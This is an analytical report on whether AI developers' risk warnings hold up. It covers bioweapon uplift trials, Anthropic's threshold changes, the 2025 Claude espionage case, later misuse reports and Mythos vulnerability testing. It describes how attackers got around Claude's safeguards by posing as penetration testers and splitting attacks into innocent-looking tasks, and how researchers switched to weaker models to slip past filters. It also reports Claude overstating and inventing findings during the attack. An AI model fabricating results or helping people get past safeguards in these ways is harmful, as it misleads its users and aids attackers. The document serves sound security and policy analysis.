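In its trial, Anthropic asked people to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It hired the participants through two contracting firms, put eight to ten in each group, and gave them up to two days. One group used only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biosecurity staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

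The internet group scored 25% ± 13 points on average, compared with 63% ± 13 for the group with Opus 4 and 42% ± 11 for the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Dividing each score by the internet group's gives an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Every participant's plan still had at least one critical failure, an error serious enough to make the plan fail.

The ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8, Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the danger, while it cleared Sonnet 4. This caution was justified, because a trial with fewer than a dozen people in a group cannot distinguish an acceptable model from a dangerous one. If both averages are off by their full margins, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 divided by 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 divided by 12), a range that includes both of Anthropic's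 limits.

The trial was also poorly suited to proving danger. From a starting score of 25%, the fivefold improvement would have required a score of 125%. The card's alternative trigger is a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, because it would have required a score of 105%.

The trial shows at most that Opus 4 helped people write better plans. Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, in which an attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill. It had already run a laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight people and basic procedures. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign of uplift in that pilot, although all participants, including those without Claude, did surprisingly well. In the same post, the company wrote that "our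 aim is not alarmism" and placed AI-assisted biological attacks among unlikely events with very large consequences. It also announced that it was helping to fund a much larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial funded by those two funders. The non-profit Active Site ran it in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Each also had one representative on the advisory board that approved publication. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

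The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, without instructions, and used harmless materials for five tasks that simulated the work of producing a virus. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

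Only nine people did, four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of this size could easily be chance. On cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. It was ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, although this seldom led to a finished task.

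Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI help making success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. They estimated the probability of any benefit at about 85%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the analysis they had registered in advance.

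### What the laboratory result can and cannot settle

The trial bears directly on the warnings of 2025 because participants had access to the models those warnings were about. They could use Claude Opus 4 from the first day and GPT-5 from August 7, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial makes it seem unlikely that these models could quickly turn a beginner into a competent virologist, which is one way to read "cannot rule out". The planners had expected more, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

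But the trial does not rule out that the models helped. The researchers calculated that, with so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, an increase that would matter a great deal to a government.

The laboratory trial is even less informative about later models, which scored much higher on biology tests by 2026. It also cannot show what a trained user could do, because participants had four hours of general training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. The data company Scale AI found signs that people also underused models in written tests, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI help scored 28%, better than the experts' 22%, but the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices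 were therefore getting only about half of what the models could provide, and people may improve with practice. However, trial participants who used AI more heavily did no better at cell culture than the rest.

The conditions were in some ways easier than a real attacker's. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they had no need to hide their work. They also never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against concluding that the participants could have set up a laboratory or finished such a project by themselves. Because materials and equipment were supplied, the trial also did not test whether AI helps people obtain them.

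As of October 2026, no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models had appeared, so the best experiment tested models that are more than a year old. It weakens the strongest reading of the 2025 warnings but does not refute what the companies wrote.

### Is laboratory skill the obstacle?

Many biologists doubt the warnings because much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. An experienced worker can, for example, notice that cells look unhealthy or guess which step of a failed experiment went wrong. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that making a deadly agent "is not as simple as" following the written science.

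Olvera, who writes for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, illustrates the objection with a seven-step project in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. If each step has a 50% chance of working, all seven succeed less than 1% of the time, and helping with only one changes little. Olvera thinks AI helps substantially with research, planning and finding materials, while the later steps remain physical work.

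The strength of this argument depends on how many steps AI improves. If AI made one of the seven steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task, the chance of completing the project would rise from 0.8% to 1.1%. If it improved all seven by that much, the chance would rise to about 9%, nearly twelve times the starting figure. The laboratory trial gives no sign of such compounding. Hong and colleagues estimated the advantage over the whole core sequence at 1.32 times, slightly below their estimate for a typical task, though with wide uncertainty.

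Anthropic replies that tacit knowledge may be a smaller barrier than people assume, citing its eight-person pilot, in which beginners did well even without AI. A pilot so small and simple proves little, but the larger trial's results partly match. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Nearly everyone failed at assembling DNA and at producing the virus.

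The reason for those failures matters more than the failure rate. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later examined the participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

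If the novices failed because they lacked hand skills that can't be taught, better models would make little difference. But if bad advice stopped them, more accurate models should help, and the 2025 result is less reassuring about the models of 2026. The evidence so far partly supports both explanations. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became surer that it would have helped them.

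Several biosecurity experts who have tested the models are more worried than the trial would suggest. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask", with a cunning he found chilling. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, reported answers that combined scientific knowledge with planning. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) relays both accounts from the New York Times. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between having a model assemble the information and having to search for the pieces, probably without success.

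These experts are qualified to judge whether an answer is correct and dangerous. But they already have the knowledge a novice would need to recognise a good answer and act on it, so their alarm is better evidence of what a model can provide than of what a beginner can do with it. The outside experts OpenAI consulted about ChatGPT agent made much the same distinction.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to Relman and Esvelt by telling the New York Times that their models' answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. All three had by then strengthened their precautions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices. The two positions are compatible if the companies meant only the public versions with safeguards on, but the companies still played down the danger when outsiders raised the alarm about products already on sale, which shows that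 they do not always play it up.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its 2026 system cards. A model reaches CB-1, which concerns known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. The wording is close to that of the threshold for the ASL-3 protections of 2025. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and much more capable attackers.

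The language on CB-1 became firmer in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release generally. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on the system card, the model had probably crossed CB-1 and could save even experts substantial time. In another Anthropic trial, people planned virology work with the model's help. *Section 2*, from the same notes, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures per participant with Mythos Preview, against 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. A difference of about one failure may be chance, since people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.5 is only 1.3. In a separate exercise on catastrophic scenarios, graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

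In the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that "we treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities, and it did the same for Claude Opus 5 in July. The company now acts on the assumption that its best models can help people with basic training make known weapons, and it is more confident of this than it was in 2025. But the classification rests on written tests, planning exercises and expert opinion, as it did for Opus 4, and nobody has shown in a laboratory that a novice can make such a weapon with a model's help.

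Anthropic does not put every model in this class. It released Sonnet 4 in 2025 without the stricter protections, and in 2026 it described the help that Claude Sonnet 5 could give unskilled attackers as "limited". Its warnings therefore follow its test results to some extent. However, the models with the gravest warnings are also the most powerful ones it sells, so a sceptic could still read the warnings as advertising.

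Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In the same passage it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This asserts that the model has a capability, which is a much stronger claim than "cannot rule out".

Shortly before, Anthropic had reworded its CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' published terms, compares the two versions in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The old version focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new one, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but under the old wording a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers would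 seem close to the threshold and perhaps over it. The change made the more serious declaration harder to trigger, which a company that wanted to sound as alarming as possible would have had little reason to do.

The label may have made little practical difference for Mythos 5. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds with the model, although it judged that it had met only CB-1. If so, Anthropic took precautions because it was unsure but declared only what it thought it could support, as it had with Opus 4.

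Outsiders find CB-2 even harder to check than CB-1. In September 2026, the group MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for a later model, Mythos 5.1, and noted that Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on tests that require a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of came from a May 2026 system card. Testing whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist requires judges with that rare level of expertise, whereas a novice trial can recruit students.

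Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Payments on that scale are better evidence that a company believes its warnings than the wording of a system card. But the lab will also use AI to develop medicines and vaccines, a market both companies want to serve, so part of the money may be an ordinary investment.

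## Reports of real attacks: the Claude espionage case of 2025 and later threat reports

Anthropic's biological warnings concern what someone might do with a model. In November 2025, the company reported that hackers had already used Claude to break into several organisations. Outsiders can in principle check such a report more easily than a forecast, but almost all the public evidence in this case still comes from Anthropic.

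### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company noticed in mid-September 2025 and investigated over the next ten days. Anthropic identified the attackers as a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, which Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* puts at four. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and the authorities, and published its account on November 13.

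The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can run commands as well as write text. They built software around it that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers posed as employees of security firms testing a client's defences. Claude looked for weak points in networks, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials and sorted the data it extracted. The attackers themselves chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scanning to attack and the choice of which data to take.

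Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It believed this was the first documented attack of its size in which people did so little. A few months earlier, it had reported on criminals who also used Claude to carry out intrusions, but people had directed those intrusions throughout.

Anthropic also disclosed that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This admission makes the account somewhat more believable, because a company that only wanted to advertise its model's power would have had little reason to include it.

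### What the 80 to 90% measures

The percentage is a share of the hands-on work during an attack. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. It did publish times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. Even if the shortest run had the longest review, the operator's share of the time would be only about a seventh, which fits Anthropic's estimate.

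However, these times don't include the work of building the software that ran the attacks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this "the hardest part of this entire system" in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. He also said Anthropic had not called the attack fully automatic because Claude had to wait for a person to review its list of a target's systems before going further.

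Klein's description is more modest than one of Anthropic's published conclusions, that groups with less experience and fewer resources could now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind. If the software was the hardest part, a group without good programmers would have struggled to copy the campaign in 2025. By the time of Anthropic's next threat report, someone had published similar software for anyone to download, which removed that obstacle.

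Others who repeated the story dropped many of its qualifications. The headline of Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) gives only the top of the range and omits the word "tactical". In a letter to the National Cyber Director, the US senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote that Claude had executed 80 to 90% of the operation "without any human involvement". CyberScoop reported at the start of its article that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said they targeted about that many. The most accurate short description is in the heading of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), which calls the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

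### The complaint about missing evidence

Security researchers objected mainly that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attacker, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that other organisations can search for in their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that without such indicators the report gave defenders nothing to act on, and that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

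Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but shared some of these concerns. She pointed out that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up, which ones the attackers could have done with standard tools, or how often people had to step in.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. This is a partial answer, because some people outside the company can check the account, but the public cannot see who they are or what they found. He told CyberScoop only that Anthropic had not wanted to share the indicators with the general public.

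The two sides disagreed less about novelty than they seemed to. Anthropic had written that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and that the attackers' own software mainly connected these tools to Claude. It described the speed of the operation and how little direction it needed as new. Researchers at New York University had built a similar system earlier in 2025, using ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, but the GTG-1002 campaign, unlike theirs, had real victims.

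### The charge of a regulatory motive

After Anthropic's report, Senator Chris Murphy called for AI regulation to become a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules written to their own advantage. He said they were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, has also accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

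LeCun had an interest of his own, because Meta had released models openly. He also reposted an exchange in which someone asked Claude whether Anthropic's report contained evidence for its claims. Claude could identify gaps in the report, but it had no more information about the attack than any other reader.

The report was awkward as propaganda because Anthropic had to tell customers and legislators that hackers had got past its safeguards with a cover story and used its product to break into several organisations. But the report also had some value as advertising. It portrayed Claude as able to do the work of a team of hackers and ended with a recommendation that security teams use AI, which Anthropic sells, for defence. Neither point establishes whether the attack took place.

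### Was it the Chinese state?

Klein gave CyberScoop several reasons for the attribution. The attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and their targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence, since private contractors keep them too. The overlap with earlier groups would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published that evidence, and Klein said there was more he could not disclose.

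Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted that the attack had happened but thought the choice of tool was odd, because a Chinese state group could use private models and an American company with a large security team was likely to notice it. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. They may also have found Claude better than the alternatives. Anthropic has since described many other people in China who used Claude despite the company's ban on their region, and it links some of them to police and state security bodies. This makes the choice less strange, though the evidence again comes from Anthropic.

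### Who has confirmed the campaign

By October 2026, no government, victim or other security firm appeared to have published its own evidence about GTG-1002. The strongest apparent confirmation, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, adds no independent support because its details match Anthropic's report point by point. The entry, part of a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" group.

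Much of what officials and experts have said about the campaign also relies on Anthropic's account. Rob Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, written for the training organisation SANS, calls it "something that actually happened", but he was writing about a congressional hearing at which Anthropic testified. He also places all the targets in the United States, which contradicts Anthropic. The House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript of the hearing, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), lists four witnesses, from Anthropic, Google, a quantum-security company and an investment firm. None represented a victim or an intelligence agency. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that subcommittee members nevertheless focused their questions on Anthropic's report.

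Hassan and Ernst asked when Anthropic had told the government, which agencies were investigating, whether the hackers had targeted or breached any US agencies or contractors, and whether officials knew of similar cases. They requested answers by January 9, 2026. These questions would help most because public answers would provide the outside check that the case lacks.

Anthropic's wording has varied. In 2025 it attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", but in September 2026 it referred to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". This may be loose phrasing rather than a correction, since the company's share prospectus, according to NDTV Profit's summary, again says the group was state-sponsored.

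The lack of public confirmation from others is only weak evidence against Anthropic's account, because victims of espionage often prefer not to identify themselves. The organisations and authorities that Anthropic says it contacted could have contradicted it, and none is known to have done so. Someone therefore very likely used Claude in real break-ins. Exactly how much of the work Claude did and whether the attackers were linked to the Chinese state are less certain, because only Anthropic and its chosen partners have seen the relevant logs and intelligence.

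### What a threat report can and cannot show

A developer can see only what people do with its own models. *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), from the security firm Trend Micro, describes a China-aligned hacking group that had installed on one of its servers an AI coding tool from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Anthropic would not normally see such work. It acknowledged this limit in 2025, but still wrote that its case "likely reflects consistent patterns" across the most advanced models, which was a reasonable guess that its logs could not support.

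The company also chooses which cases to report. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September report, describes its examples as the "most notable and novel" the company has found, not as typical misuse. They show what some attackers have managed to do, but not how common such attacks are. If the next report describes twice as many, the reason could be more attacks, better detection or a larger team of investigators. Attackers who were careful enough to avoid detection do not appear.

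Working out how much the model helped is even harder. Anthropic tries to assess uplift in these cases from the speed, scale and depth of an attack. But investigators of a real attack have no comparison group of similar hackers who worked without AI, whereas the laboratory trial with novices had an internet-only group.

Finally, "disrupted" often means that Anthropic stopped an operation after it had done damage. Veiga (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that Anthropic had "blocked efforts" to use its models for cyberattacks and other malicious activity. But in many of the cases from September 2026, the attackers had already stolen data. In another, Anthropic banned a user who had built a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the ban did not affect the finished system because it runs without Claude.

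### Cyberattacks in the September 2026 report

The September 2026 report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It partly addresses the previous year's complaints by publishing indicators, such as domains and internet addresses, for several operations. Outside evidence also supports some cases. In July 2026, Microsoft had described how one Russian-speaking group stole data and spread malware. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, had tipped Anthropic off about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed the identities of people in it. Readers have better reason to believe these accounts than the one about GTG-1002.

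| Attackers, as Anthropic describes them | What they reportedly achieved | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Targeted more than 20 organisations; took over 300,000 identity records from one government agency | Ran much of the phishing; rebuilt malware after security products detected it |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Stole over a terabyte from one company; reached the data of about 200 client organisations through another | Did nearly all the work in one bulk theft |
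| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations; took student and citizen records | Searched for unknown software flaws while its operators were away |
| One French-speaking activist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets | Helped build tools for intrusion and for searching the stolen data |

Anthropic concludes that none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers stole passwords, sent deceptive emails and exploited unpatched systems, as hackers did before. But the attacks took less time and labor. Some break-ins took only two or three hours, and individual operators handled dozens of victims at once. Several groups used attack software that anyone can download and that provides much of the functionality the GTG-1002 hackers had to build for themselves.

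Trend Micro reported similar findings. It found that the China-aligned group it studied had used AI to improve an already public attack program so that the program could scan for vulnerable websites on a large scale. Trend Micro does not compete with Anthropic in selling AI models, so its agreement is more useful than another developer's.

But "faster versions of old attacks" slightly understates the danger. According to Anthropic, the Chinese-speaking group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own test environment. The activist exploited an undocumented weakness in WordPress, the website software. Although the kinds of attack were old, defenders cannot repair flaws they do not know about. If AI makes such flaws easy to find, the added speed could give a new ability to groups that previously had to wait for someone else to find them.

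Anthropic makes a bolder claim under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its best example is the activist, who alone carried out a campaign that might once have needed a team. But he also built his own scanning program. The two students studied computing, and one had interned at a security company. These cases show AI multiplying the output of people with some skill, and are weaker evidence that it can replace skill. Anthropic also notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so the most autonomous attacks were not always the most harmful.

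### Propaganda, seven years after GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI mainly feared that GPT-2 would be used for propaganda and fake news. Anthropic's report describes nine influence operations. In one, a French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles drew little visible response from real readers, and Anthropic found the same in most of its cases. Operations reached the most real people when state media, such as radio stations, distributed their material.

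OpenAI was therefore right that people would eventually use language models to mass-produce propaganda. But propagandists now seem to struggle mainly with finding an audience, and making text easier to produce does little to help with that. Anthropic may also have caught some of these operations before they could build a following.

### Weapons and pathogens

Six cases involve conventional weapons, which mostly fall outside catastrophic misuse. In the most advanced case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to work on guidance systems for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards stopped many of its requests, but not all. The group fired a guided rocket in a test that apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. In the four cases where people were developing weapons, they already had the hardware and relevant expertise, and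 used Claude for the software.

The five biological cases are closer to the subject of the system cards. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of this kind from its own platform. It withheld the names of countries and institutions, and it does not claim that the scientists meant harm. Their work was dual-use, meaning the same knowledge could help make a vaccine or a weapon.

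In one case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters had blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones, and the company judged that they gave mainly clerical help. In another, someone had Claude Opus 5 spend about an hour drafting a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters let this through because the project aimed to weaken a virus. A third case shows the limits of banning accounts. Anthropic shut down a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, but its operator was back within days and later sent other companies' models questions that Claude would refuse.

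Anthropic writes that these cases matter because they show that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls, and that they are not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic's restraint in interpreting the cases makes the report more credible. However, the company also uses them to argue that it should verify the identity of users who want advanced biological help and keep records of what they do, a policy it already favoured.

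The cases provide little evidence for or against the warnings in Anthropic's system cards. The safeguards of 2025 were meant for people with basic technical training, but the people in these five cases were working scientists. Anthropic also found no one using its Fable or Mythos models for cyberattacks or biological misuse, although its most serious warnings are about those models. That could mean that the safeguards and restricted access worked, that attackers found the cheaper models good enough, or that Anthropic failed to detect misuse.

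## Claude Mythos in 2026: a model restricted for its ability to find software flaws

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the general public because it was so good at breaking into software. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic could point to flaws in named programs, which their maintainers could check. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, and three days later the US government forced that model offline.

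### The announcement and Project Glasswing

A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker could use and that the software's developers do not yet know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that many were critical.

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving the model to defenders first, so they can fix flaws before attackers have models of similar ability. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

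Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, at least for a time, which makes this warning a more costly signal than a paragraph in a system card. But the credits it gave partners were for its own product, and once those ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. The choice of partners is better evidence for the warning. Google and Microsoft sell competing AI products, and security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks would soon have noticed if the model found no flaws.

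### What Anthropic measured

Mythos Preview scored near the top of most of Anthropic's older security benchmarks, but a model can do well on known flaws by remembering them from its training data. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues therefore had it look for unreported flaws (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). They put each program and its source code in an isolated environment and had the model rank the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model, told little more than to find a vulnerability, then worked through the files. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test for suspected flaws, and wrote a report with a demonstration. Another copy then judged whether the reported flaw was real and important.

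Most of the flaws were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place. Anthropic chose these partly because a standard tool detects them when a demonstration of the flaw runs, which exposes any false claims by the model. Claude had made false claims during the espionage campaign of 2025.

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. Automated tools had run the flawed line of code five million times without detecting the problem.

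These examples are less alarming than the announcement. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not control it, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. The model failed to build a working exploit for another flaw they described, in software that separates customers' programs on shared cloud computers. But it did write an exploit that gave a stranger full control of a server running the FreeBSD operating system, and several that gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine. One of the Linux exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

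Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its next-best model:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Turning known flaws in Firefox into working exploits | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes |
| Mild crashes, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Full control of a program's operation, in the same test | 0 | 10 |

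Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many mild crashes as Opus 4.6, but it often built working exploits, which Opus 4.6 almost never did. Carlini and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 had already found serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked". Mythos Preview therefore improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the ability to build exploits was one of Anthropic's primary reasons for the limited release.

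Two of Anthropic's claims have weaker support. One is that engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning. This is an anecdote about technically skilled staff, and Anthropic gave no count of failures and no comparison group.

The claim of thousands of serious flaws depends on the model's own severity ratings. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports, agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if the ratings were as accurate for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws. But the 198 may not be typical, because Anthropic sends the findings it considers most severe to human reviewers first.

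### What software maintainers could confirm

According to Anthropic, maintainers had already patched the flaws it described in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux. All three publish their source code, so anyone can inspect the repairs. A patch shows that the maintainers accepted the flaw as real and worth fixing, but it doesn't show that an attacker could have done much with it. Firefox's developers had also confirmed all 112 flaws that Anthropic sent them earlier, but Opus 4.6 had found those, not Mythos.

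In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Anthropic kept the rest secret because publishing them would have helped attackers, and admitted that this made some of its claims difficult to verify. As a partial remedy, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from its unreleased documents. Nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash, but anyone can check that the two match once Anthropic releases the document, which it promised to do within 135 days of reporting each flaw. A match would prove that the company already had the document in April, but readers would still have to judge how serious the flaw was.

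Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) reports that partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own searches because many of the partners were examining software they knew well, but it was still Anthropic that reported the total.

Researchers have also tried to reproduce the April finds with smaller models, but the value of their results depends heavily on how they set up the test. Mythos Preview needed about a thousand runs to search OpenBSD, so a small model that is given the faulty passage skips most of the work. A fair test would also include the repaired version, because a model that calls every passage dangerous would appear to find every flaw. If a small model passed such a test, Anthropic would have overstated how rare the skill was, but the flaws would still be real, and more people would be able to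 find them.

### A simulated network with 32 steps

The most useful outside test came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence to take it over. Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 16 steps on average. In April, Mythos Preview finished all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

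This result supports Anthropic's main claim with evidence from outside the company. Finding a flaw is only one part of a real attack, and AISI's test required the model to work through a long series of different tasks. However, the scores are imprecise because each comes from only ten attempts. Even if the April and May versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

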